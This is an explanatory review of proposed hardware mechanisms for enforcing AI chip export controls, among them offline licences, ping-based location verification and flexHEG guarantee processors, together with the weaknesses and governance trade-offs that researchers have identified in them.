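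RAND compares offline licensing to Intel On Demand, under which Intel sells processors with some features locked until the customer pays for them. The product shows that a manufacturer can make and sell licensed hardware, but not that the lock would survive a determined attack. Intel's customers have less reason to attack it, because they can buy the locked features from Intel, whereas someone with a smuggled AI chip can't legally buy what breaking its lock would give them.

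### Acting on evidence and running out of permission

Evidence is useful only if someone can act on it. If a chip signs a message that places it in Shenzhen, American officials cannot go and collect it, but they can, for instance, stop the next shipment to the Malaysian reseller that bought it. Evidence therefore works best against buyers who want something more from the supplier or the regulator, such as more chips, or who live where a court can reach them, while other buyers can ignore it.

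The buyer can also disconnect the chip. Missing reports are weak evidence of smuggling, because many lawful chips also send none, including spares in storage and chips that process military or medical data on isolated networks. Someone has to visit or at least ask questions to tell these from smuggled chips, and a smuggler is unlikely to answer questions.

A licensed chip stops running unless its owner renews the licence. The licence can therefore run out on a disconnected chip, which an "off" command would never reach, even in a building that the regulator does not know exists. A chip smuggled on the day it received a 90-day licence would work for another 90 days, and longer if the owner had saved up several licences. Shorter licences reduce this delay, but honest customers have to return to the issuer more often.

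Mistakes also have worse consequences in a licensing system. A false alarm from a reporting system might take the owner an afternoon to explain, whereas the same mistake in a licensing system could stop a training run. How serious this is depends on whether chips are stopped separately or together. If the licence check wrongly stopped one chip in 100,000 each day, separately, Meta's Llama 3.1 cluster of 16,384 chips would lose a chip about once every six days. That would add little to the nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day that Meta already had from hardware faults and other causes.

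It would certainly notice if all 16,384 licences expired during a failure at the issuer. Issuers could reduce this risk by staggering the expiry dates, or by letting chips run for a few days after a licence lapses. Staggering the dates does little to help smugglers, but a grace period would let their chips run for the extra days too.

Licensing also gives the issuer power over every customer. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, since many states would not accept another government being able to stop their data centres. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. Chips that provide evidence concentrate power less, because several governments can check the same signature with the same public key and each can decide for itself how to respond.

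### Renewing a licence only after a check

The issuer of a licence cannot tell from the licence alone when to refuse a renewal. The smuggler who showed inspectors 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre and then shipped them to China could have kept applying for renewals in the shell company's name. The issuer would have had no reason to refuse as long as the company looked legitimate.

A location check could give the issuer a reason to refuse to renew a chip's licence. Before renewing a licence for, say, 30 days, the issuer would require the chip to show that it was still near its declared data centre by answering trusted servers quickly enough. A chip in China could not answer in time, so its licence would run out. On its own, the location check would only provide evidence and leave the chip running. O'Gara and colleagues describe both reporting the location to a regulator and using the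 result to lock chips in prohibited places.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* also proposes that regulators require attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. Otherwise, an owner who expected a cut-off could save licences for later. The attestation concerns the chip's own record of licences, so the regulator does not need to know where the chip is or what it has computed.

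Evidence in turn relies on restriction, because a signed report can be trusted only if the chip will not start with unapproved firmware. Licence renewals also help keep the firmware current. CNAS wants the security module to block outdated versions, but a disconnected chip cannot detect that a newer version exists. If its licence expires every month, the issuer can require the latest version at each renewal.

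When a licence depends on a location check, however, an error in the check can stop the chip from working. A congested network delays the chip's answers and makes it look further away than it is. In a reporting system, someone would ask the owner about the result, but if renewal were automatic, a data centre could lose the use of its chips because of a bad connection. The issuer could instead grant a short extension after a failed check and ask the owner to explain. This is a sensible compromise if someone can visit the site when the explanation is poor, but if the owner is openly hostile and out of reach, the extension mostly gives a smuggler more computing time.

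### Heim's doubts and Rohlf's objections

Heim co-wrote RAND's paper, but in his other work that year he was cautious about how much the hardware could do. In February 2024 he, Girish Sastry and others published a survey of computing power as a means of governing AI. Ansari reports that the survey called hardware-based remote enforcement "highly speculative" and "unproven". In a separate paper, Heim and colleagues found that no one could yet verify the details of a workload without directly observing the customer's code or data, though they expected trusted execution environments to come closer to making this possible.

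CNAS sounds more confident, noting that manufacturers have already deployed much of the required functionality and expecting moderate effort to close most of the gaps. But it also names hardware security as the main technical challenge. It proposes the staged rollout and the prizes because the mechanisms need substantial testing before anyone relies on them against a hostile owner. CNAS and Heim therefore disagree mostly about how encouraging it is that the parts exist. Heim's caution looks better supported for enforcement, because nobody had shown that the assembled system would withstand someone attacking the chip in a laboratory. For simple evidence, such as a signed statement of which firmware a chip is running, CNAS could point to products already in use.

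Kulp and Heim returned to the subject a year later with colleagues in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025). They proposed six layers of verification so that an agreement would not depend on a single mechanism. They considered the approach promising but wanted guardrails, and noted that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

In April 2024, the security engineer Chris Rohlf reviewed both think tanks' reports and looked more closely at how the chips could be attacked. Rohlf (2024) expects a state to obtain many chips, extract the firmware and search it for mistakes, and perhaps steal the source code from the manufacturer. CNAS had cited the iPhone's security processor as an example of hardware that has largely resisted attack. Rohlf agrees, but argues that a government trying to escape export controls would spend far more than anyone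 has spent on unlocking iPhones.

Rohlf considers the cost of an attack less important than whether the attacker has to pay it again for every chip. If a $10 million effort found a firmware flaw that worked on 100,000 chips, the cost would be $100 a chip, which is negligible for hardware that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. If the attacker instead had to spend $10,000 in a laboratory on each chip, unlocking all 100,000 would cost $1 billion. To make attackers work on each chip separately, Rohlf suggests a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a different secret key for each chip from tiny manufacturing variations. This would not help if a firmware flaw let the attacker bypass the check without the key.

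CNAS's main answer to such flaws is to require updates. Rohlf doubts that this will work as well as it does for ordinary software, because the chips are in the adversary's hands. If the owner has not yet attacked the chip, an expiring licence helps because the owner must eventually install the update or lose the use of the chip. But once the owner has used the flaw to disable the licence check, the chip keeps working after the licence expires, with or without the update.

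Rohlf also argues that the mechanisms offer no protection unless every chip fast enough to fall under the export controls has one, because an adversary will buy chips that don't. CNAS replies in effect that a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only those countries would have to coordinate. This argument covers future chips from the leading manufacturers, but not chips already sold or those that China makes itself.

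"No protection at all" still seems too strong. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of China's AI computing power. If licences stopped newly smuggled chips from working, China's older chips would keep running, but it would have to replace the smuggled supply with domestic production or rented computing. The benefit would shrink as Chinese factories improved, and Rohlf notes that China had signalled plans to start 18 semiconductor projects in 2024.

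## Spring 2024: Location checks and licences that existing chips could run

The hardened chips CNAS wanted were still years away, but in April 2024 two papers described simpler mechanisms that manufacturers might add to existing chips with a firmware update. In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, a co-author of the CNAS report, proposed a way to check a chip's location. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) worked out how a chip could enforce the offline licences that CNAS and RAND had outlined.

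### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification relies on trusted servers at known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with its private key and sends back. The landmark times the round trip and checks the signature. As with attestation, the signature identifies the chip, and the new number prevents an earlier answer from being reused. The landmark can do all the timing, so the check doesn't depend on a clock the owner controls.

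Because no signal travels faster than light, the time limits how far away the chip can be. If *t* is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and *v* is the fastest speed at which a signal could travel, the distance *D* satisfies:

*D* ≤ *v* × *t*/2

If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip must be within 1,500 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away. The reply therefore rules out China, apart from a few military outposts on reefs in the Spratly Islands. A chip in Shenzhen, 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply.

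The reply shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km of Singapore, an area that also includes Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta, Bangkok and Ho Chi Minh City. Replies to several landmarks would narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them. But IAPS points out that a regulator looking for smuggled chips only has to establish that a chip is not in a forbidden country, and one sufficiently quick reply can do that.

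Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at only about 200 km per millisecond, and using this speed gives a smaller radius. In an IAPS example based on real network measurements, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The average one-way time is 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and so outside China. If the company instead resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the radius to 4,848 km. The regulator can then no longer rule out that the chip is in China and has a reason to investigate.

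If the regulator assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the radius for the Tokyo chip would be 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. No signal can travel faster than this stricter assumption allows, but here it would put a lawful chip under suspicion. After some experiments with real network times, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem for this chip, so a regulator can use the stricter assumption if it has enough servers close to the data centres.

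### Slow networks and faster connections

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering about 11,050 km between cities 7,500 km apart. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. At the speed of light in fibre, a signal could travel 35,600 km each way in that time. No two places on Earth are that far apart, so the measurement cannot rule out any location.

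These detours, congestion and the time the chip takes to sign its answer can only delay the reply. They enlarge the area where the chip might be but cannot make a distant chip look closer. The same is true if the owner deliberately adds a delay or sends the traffic through a virtual private network. However, a lawful chip on a bad connection may fail the check. An implementation outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, therefore recommends that each landmark ping the chip about 20 times and use the fastest reply, which contains the least unnecessary delay. It also recommends that regulators compare results over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious.

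Added delay can, however, defeat a system that estimates a chip's most likely position instead of setting an outer limit on its distance. An owner can shift the estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment by Gill and colleagues in which such attacks moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km and had a 74% chance of escaping detection. For smuggling cases, IAPS suggests a fixed time limit, with the regulator not clearing any chip that takes longer to reply, whatever position the other measurements indicate.

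IAPS also warns about dark fibre, which is spare cable that someone can lease for private use. Messages on it avoid congestion and detours, so they arrive sooner than they would over the public internet. But light is no faster in a private cable, so dark fibre cannot beat a limit that already assumes 200 km per millisecond over the shortest possible route. It becomes useful to a smuggler if the regulator assumes slower, more typical internet speeds to flag fewer lawful chips, as the implementation outline does. Its landmarks ping one another, and the results are used to fit a curve that covers about 95% of the distances observed for each delay, so a smuggler with an unusually good connection could be among the other 5%.

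Sending a signal faster than fibre allows would take something like a radio or laser link. Some stock traders use microwave links to save a few milliseconds between exchanges. For a smuggled chip, IAPS thinks that converting the signal between fibre and radio might cancel out the time saved. A regulator that is still worried can assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum and build more landmarks.

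The method is weakest near borders, where an attacker gains a lot from a small error. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which adds one millisecond to a round trip in fibre. IAPS estimates that a smuggler could lease dark fibre between them for $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which is affordable for anyone with thousands of AI chips. Landmarks have to be much denser in such places than in regions like South America.

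Two tests by other researchers give some idea of how accurate location checks are. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a working location service, focused on the United States, that located computers to within 100 km across much of that area. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on a rented AI chip in which a check based on speed-of-light limits correctly accepted the true data centre and rejected nine of eleven false ones around the world, a good result for such a simple test.

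In the same test, one of the 169 measuring computers recorded a physically impossible round trip of less than a millisecond from a supposedly distant place, because the computer's registered location was wrong. The distance limit is valid only if the regulator knows where its own landmark servers are and can trust their reports. An attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a chip's estimated position by about 700 km, according to research by Jiang and colleagues that IAPS cites. Landmarks inside China would be the easiest for the Chinese government to take over, but the check against smuggling does not need any there.

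### Keeping the key in the chip

Smugglers who copied a chip's private key could install it in a cheap computer in Singapore, which would respond to the landmark server while the AI chip ran in Shenzhen. The response times would be consistent with a chip in Singapore because the computer would be there.

The key must therefore never leave the AI chip, even to reach the server's main processor. Most AI chips cannot manage an internet connection themselves, so the implementation outline has the main processor relay the messages. If the owner left that processor in Singapore and moved only the AI chip to Shenzhen, each random number would still have to travel to Shenzhen for a signature and back, and the landmark would measure the extra delay.

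In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Petrie noted that Nvidia's public documents describe the secret key as being on the die, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel are less reassured, noting that focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes could extract the key and that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing features to withstand advanced physical attacks. A laboratory would have to extract the key from every chip it wanted to hide, but this might be worth the cost for expensive chips.

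Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In their test, the parts of a chip compete to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint. Before sale, the manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for a large set of random starting numbers. The landmark would later have the chip repeat the test with one of those numbers. On 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better of two runs identified it every time.

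But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, a long time for a method that depends on milliseconds. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner who made the test run faster could use the time saved to hide a greater distance. Cutting the run time by only 1% would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a round trip over 2,900 km of fibre, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel also have yet to show that the fingerprints stay the same as chips age or change temperature, so the method is far from replacing keys.

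### Why not GPS, and what the check costs

GPS can locate a device to within 3 to 100 metres, compared with roughly 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods. However, satellite signals often do not penetrate data centre walls, and the owner controls what reaches the antenna. IAPS cites researchers who built a device to fake GPS signals for about $200, and others who steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything.

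Newer satellite signals carry a digital signature. The implementation outline suggests using signed signals from Galileo, the European satellite system, as a supplement in data centres near borders, where the owner would have to install an antenna. IAPS cautions that even signed signals might be vulnerable to someone who records and rebroadcasts them. For most exports, knowing that a chip is not in China is more useful than having a precise position that its owner could have faked.

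The location check does not reveal who uses the chip or why, which its defenders see as good for privacy. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the check would not reveal what a customer was doing or even exactly where the chip was.

A chip that is switched off cannot respond to a location check. IAPS noted in September 2026 that the method works only once somebody has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it cannot detect a diversion during shipping or storage. The regulator would learn that the chip had never appeared at its destination, but not where it had gone. The implementation outline would require owners to report when they resell or retire a chip, which would explain some of the missing responses.

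IAPS estimated in 2024 that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It expected the system to need several dozen landmarks at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. It also thought that Nvidia's and AMD's chips already had security hardware that could probably do the signing after a firmware update.

Later estimates are considerably higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS figure of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Firmware might cost up to another $1 million. The higher server estimate is about the price of 400 AI chips at $30,000 each, so cost is not a strong objection. An early demonstration on H100s used rented Google servers, which suggests that nobody would have to build a new network.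 Nvidia has since developed its own location software. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia now requires some cloud companies outside the US to use the software.

### The life of a licence

Petrie wanted the simplest form of offline licensing that a manufacturer could release quickly, ideally for chips already sold. The chip must reject unapproved or outdated firmware. It also needs a permanent identity and some memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie considered attestation, several independent usage meters, and tamper-evident packaging useful but less important.

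A licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits. Petrie's example licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which an H100 running at about 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in a week. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. They are a poor measure of useful work, because a chip keeps ticking while it waits for data.

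The owner first sends the regulator a list of chip identities, and perhaps details of who will use the chips, where and for what. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for each chip. Petrie would let the manufacturer distribute the licences but not decide who gets them, because the manufacturer could get bad publicity for refusing a customer. The owner of a data centre with no internet connection could apply by email and carry the files in.

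When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks the regulator's signature with a public key built into the firmware and confirms that the licence names this chip. The licence number must also be higher than any the chip has already used, and the allowance must be a plausible amount. If these checks pass, the firmware records the number in protected memory, adds the allowance to a counter and lets the chip run. The counter runs down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it displays a request for one and stays stopped. Ansari notes that RAND's version would instead reduce the chip to 1% of its normal performance.

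The file includes the chip's identity so that an owner cannot buy one licence and copy it to thousands of chips, and a licence number so that the owner cannot load the same file again every week. The chip records the number before it starts work, so switching the chip off halfway through does not make the licence usable again. This also means that honest customers lose any unused allowance whenever the power goes off.

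Ordinary flash memory would not be secure enough for the record, because the owner could copy its contents before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards. Signing the record would not help, as the old copy would also have a valid signature. Petrie suggests using spare electronic fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but not repair.

But an AI chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each weekly licence burned one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years, and every restart would use another fuse. To make 100 fuses last five years, each licence would have to run for at least 18 days, even if the chip never lost power. Longer licences use fewer fuses but let a stolen chip run for longer.

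For chips without suitable memory, Petrie instead proposes that the chip generate a random number at each start and ask the regulator to sign a new licence containing it. An old licence would not match the new number, so the chip would need no record of past licences and the owner could not stockpile them. But the chip could not restart until the regulator replied, so a failure of the regulator's server could keep a whole data centre offline after a power cut.

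### A year to build, and who would install it

An attacker could tamper with the counter, the code that reads it or the circuit that stops the chip, rather than with the licences. Petrie proposes that the chip compare several meters and cancel its remaining allowance if they disagree. He accepts that firmware alone cannot stop someone who modifies the hardware, but expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

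Stealing the regulator's private key would be worse, because the thief could write valid licences for every chip. Petrie suggests dividing this power among several regulators and accepting a licence only if, say, two-thirds of them sign it. The manufacturer's key is just as sensitive, since anyone holding it could approve firmware with no licence check. The manufacturer could also remove the check by mistake. In 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on cryptocurrency mining from one of its gaming cards.

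Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version would take six, and manufacturers could deploy the system within a year. These estimates were rough because the details of Nvidia's chips are not public. One reason for optimism was that a licence check treats all work alike, whereas the mining limit had to distinguish mining from other work.

New chips could leave the factory with the firmware installed and older versions blocked. Owners of chips already sold would have to install the update themselves, and smugglers would have a strong incentive not to. Petrie proposes requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. This might work for large cloud companies that want to keep buying chips, but it would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that had probably already reached China.

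No such release came within the year. In April 2026 Ansari still called enforcement built into the hardware largely theoretical, and by then Petrie (2025) had proposed a different version with licensing circuits on the die itself. The original estimate may still have been right about the engineering, but it depended on a manufacturer starting the work. Petrie thought Nvidia might do so if it could sell licensed chips to customers whom the export controls otherwise excluded, but no government offered to allow this.

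### A rule about places and a rule about people

The location check supports rules about where chips may be, while licences support rules about who may use them. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* also separates the two, listing location verification under oversight and offline licensing under enforcement. If an approved company in Kuala Lumpur sold its chips to an unapproved one across the street, the reply times would barely change, so the location check would not detect the sale. The regulator could refuse the new owner a licence, but only if it learned of the sale. If the approved company instead moved the chips to its own office in Shenzhen, the licences it already held would still work, but the location check would fail as soon as the chips connected to a landmark.

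The two designs also need different kinds of security. An attacker has to read a secret from the chip or take over the landmarks to defeat the location check. Defeating a licence requires changing how the chip behaves, for instance by running other firmware or freezing the counter, but not learning any secret. Hardware that hides its keys well might still have a counter that is easy to freeze, so a chip tested for one design has to be tested separately for the other.

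*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends both chips that deactivate outside authorized areas and licences that need periodic renewal. It expects these features to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not to replace export controls. A chip that shuts down unless it has recently passed a location check must track elapsed time, and IAPS notes that this may require a reliable clock on the chip. Petrie's counter needs no clock, but it measures only the time the chip is running. His example licence has no expiry date, so a smuggler could store a chip with several unused licences for a year, and all of them would still be valid when it reached Shenzhen.

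## August 2024 to 2025: Fixed limits and rules that can be updated

Petrie's licence and the location check each enforce one kind of rule, which their designers chose in advance. Neither could help a government that later wanted chips to refuse any large training run whose developer had skipped a safety test. In August 2024, a memo on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), proposed hardware that could enforce rules that had not yet been written. An interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), set out a possible design the same month. The group included Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who came up with the concept. Both worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, which then commissioned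 three longer reports that appeared in 2025.

According to the memo, two demands set flexHEG apart from earlier proposals. Even highly sophisticated tampering should not bypass the check without leaving the chip permanently unusable. Decision-makers should also be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Meeting both demands is difficult because attackers can try to forge new rules for any device that accepts them.

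### How much can change after the sale

The least flexible design is a limit built into the silicon. If a chip's circuits cap its outside connection at 1 GB/s, as in the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, the buyer knows that the same cap will apply in five years and that no foreign government can tighten it. But a fixed limit becomes less effective as technology changes, and distributed training and faster chips have already weakened the 1 GB/s cap.

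In its December 2024 working paper, CNAS suggested limiting fast communication to a certain number of chips, with technical parameters that the exporter could update. This would avoid committing a whole generation of hardware to one approach. The exporter could, for instance, reduce the bandwidth limit from 1 GB/s to 1 Mbps as distributed training improved. However, updating parameters would only change the numbers in an existing rule. If developers learned to train well with almost no communication, lowering the limit further would mostly harm customers who needed the bandwidth for other work, and the exporter could not use these parameters to switch the chip to counting operations instead.

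Replaceable firmware could make that switch if the chip had a trustworthy counter for it to read. FlexHEG goes further by adding a processor that can monitor most of the data entering and leaving the AI chip, so a rule can be almost any program that uses this data.

| Design | What can change after the sale | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in silicon | Nothing | Nobody |
| Adjustable parameter | A number in the rule | The exporter |
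| Replaceable firmware | The rule, within what the chip's own circuits can measure and block | Whoever holds the firmware signing key, usually the manufacturer |
| General rule-checking code | Almost any rule that the added processor can check | The parties whose keys the device accepts |

More flexible designs also give more power to whoever signs the changes. An American exporter has to obey American law, so a foreign buyer could reasonably fear that the US government would later order a stricter setting. One compromise is to limit how far the parameter can be changed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a change within a specified range could need fewer signatures than a new version of the firmware. If the hardware made that range permanent, buyers could work out the strictest possible setting before buying.

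Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that this kind of technology could make it feasible to export AI chips broadly. A buyer who would otherwise get no chips may prefer to have chips with updatable restrictions.

### The guarantee processor

The added component is called a guarantee processor in the 2025 reports and a secure processor in the earlier one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a general-purpose processor that shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and sits between the chip and the outside world. In one version, all data and instructions must pass through it to reach the chip. It can inspect or block them, and it can encrypt the chip's results so that only approved devices can read them.

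The enclosure would prevent an attacker from simply rewiring the AI chip to bypass the guarantee processor. If it detected interference, it would erase the device's secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip. Designers could also put this protection in other places.

The owner has to trust the guarantee processor too, since it can see confidential work. In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) made this trust part of the definition by requiring that the device not help anyone violate the owner's confidentiality. The designers would therefore publish the hardware design and the code, and would prevent the device from sending out information without the owner's knowledge.

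Guarantee processors could enforce a limit on the total computation used to train a model across many chips, which a meter on a single chip can't do. Each processor keeps a list of the chips that contributed to its data and how many operations each performed. When its chip sends results to another chip, it sends the list with them. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own list and, for chips on both lists, keeps the higher number.

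A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. Adding B's total of 3,000 to A's 2,000 would give 5,000, although the chips performed only 3,000 in all. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips routinely exchange.

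A developer might try to reset the count, as Shavit anticipated, by splitting one long run into several and reloading the partly trained model as if it were new data. The device could block large files unless an auditor had vouched for them or had first seen them several months earlier. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a three-month wait, a developer would need about two and a half years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> in stages.

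The count is also useless if the AI chip misreports its work. To detect this, the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne would ideally give it about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to check one of the chip's 192 main processing units.

### Putting a new rule into force

Suppose several governments agree that no developer may train a model beyond 10<sup>26</sup> operations until the model has passed a particular automated test. Engineers first write the rule as a program. When the operation count reaches the limit, the program blocks any operation that would continue the run unless it finds a signed record that the model passed. This rule is relatively easy to write because a computer can check both conditions. A rule that the model must be "safe" would first need a definition that a program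 could apply.

The engineers publish the code and compile it into a firmware file. Each government reviews the code and signs the file. The manufacturer installed the governments' public keys in the guarantee processor during assembly.

The chip's owner then loads the file. The guarantee processor checks the signatures one at a time, skipping any from signers it doesn't recognize or has already counted. If the device requires *k* signatures from a list of *n* approvers, it accepts the file once it finds *k* valid ones. An update can also change the list of approvers or the number of signatures the next update will need, so governments have to review those parts as carefully as the rule itself.

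Owners have little reason to install a stricter rule voluntarily, so each version of the rules would expire. The designers usually give three months as an example. The device would then lock or fall back on a minimal set of rules until the owner installed a current version. Licences that need regular renewal could force updates in the same way. Both methods need a reliable clock or cycle counter that the owner cannot alter.

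The owner can keep using the old rules until the deadline. Three months is long enough for about 32,000 H100s to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 40% of their full speed, so an emergency rule could take effect after the run it was supposed to stop had finished. Shorter deadlines would reduce this risk but give governments less time to agree on the next version.

A device that only provides evidence can leave rule updates to its owner, because its attestation identifies the rules it has checked. Anyone relying on the attestation can see whether those rules are current.

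### Approval by several governments

The designers respond to worries about the signing power mainly by dividing it, as Petrie had suggested for licences. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that a small group of major states or blocs act as approvers. All of them would have to sign any new rule, so none could impose one on the others. Smaller states could act together as a single approver.

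Unanimity protects against abuse, but it also lets the approver least worried about a risk block a rule to address it. Voting would be faster, but if ten of 15 votes were enough, a state with five votes could not stop the others from slowing down the type of chip it mainly used. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

A veto is more dangerous when rules expire, because one approver could refuse to sign anything and threaten to let every chip lock unless the others met its demands. It would have especially strong leverage if it had secretly found a way to disable the checks on its own chips. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version. But with only three approvers, any two could still block an extension and make demands of the third.

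Allowing any single approver to extend the rules would remove that threat, but it would make cheating easier. A government could publicly sign a strict new rule and secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer rule existed. Other governments could ask for attestations of the firmware version, but the cheating government could claim to have lost those chips in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures and cannot sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to future research.

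The designers also considered limiting what future rules could contain. A permanent baseline could, for example, always allow unrestricted computing in small clusters, whatever the approvers decided later. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. It has the same drawback as a limit in silicon, because nobody could force owners to repair a flaw in it. Its level is also hard to choose, since a generous baseline would leave little for the other rules to control and a strict one would give owners little protection. A general ban on abusive rules would be even harder to write, because it would have to define abuse precisely enough for a program to recognise it.

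Another option is to let owners decline updates, though they would presumably accept only those that gave them more freedom. This would protect buyers well, but governments could not add a restriction when they discovered a new danger. Owners could also bind their own chips to a rule for a fixed period and let others verify that they could not withdraw early. This would suit rivals who wanted an agreement without giving anyone else power over their chips.

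### When one side escapes the rules

Dividing the signing power does not help if one state finds a flaw that frees its own chips. If every approver has a veto, that state could also block the repair and leave its rivals bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rivals to estimate when such cheating would be worthwhile. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning an AI race is worth *W*. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides. If *c* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first side to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe, cheating does not pay as long as:

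*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1

If *W* is 1.5 and *c* is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as *p* is below 74%. If *W* is 2, the limit falls to 56%, so even a small head start could make cheating attractive. The model probably somewhat overstates how stable agreements are, because it treats defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat to catastrophe, which makes a race more tempting.

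The value of *p* depends partly on whether the chips enforce the rules. If an agreement relies only on verification, the other side can abandon the limits as soon as it detects cheating, which keeps *p* close to 50%. If its chips enforce the limits, it first has to find a way to disable that enforcement. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips, provided that it addressed the risks. Enforcement by the chips could be more stable if cheating for even a few hours gave one side a decisive advantage, but they don't find that very plausible at present. Their conclusion is a significant concession, since Dalrymple's original aim was for the chips to enforce the rules themselves.

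### Security, timing and prototypes

In Dalrymple's original vision, the device would check everything by itself and report nothing, so authorities would not need to know who owned a chip or where it was. According to the memo, flexHEG would therefore remove the need for chip registries, location checks and even inspections. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues thought fully automatic compliance was unlikely to be feasible. A chip that searches software for security flaws does the same computation whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. Many safety properties of advanced models are also too vague for a program to check, especially when the developer is trying to fool it.

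Petrie and colleagues also doubted that complete trust in a new device could be justified before it had been widely used. Early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of the devices' owners and locations. This would remove much of the privacy in the original proposal.

The designers also became less optimistic about the enclosure. In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether a state could break into the best existing enclosures. A year later, Petrie and Aarne judged that states probably can, at an unknown cost per device. Existing enclosures therefore probably don't meet the memo's first demand, although they might still make attacking thousands of chips too expensive.

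Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies were planning. Their own estimates make this look difficult. Manufacturers might need one to four years to build the features into all the leading chip designs, and the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, this process would end between about December 2028 and early 2033. Updating firmware or adding components to existing equipment could take two to four years, but only if integration proved straightforward.

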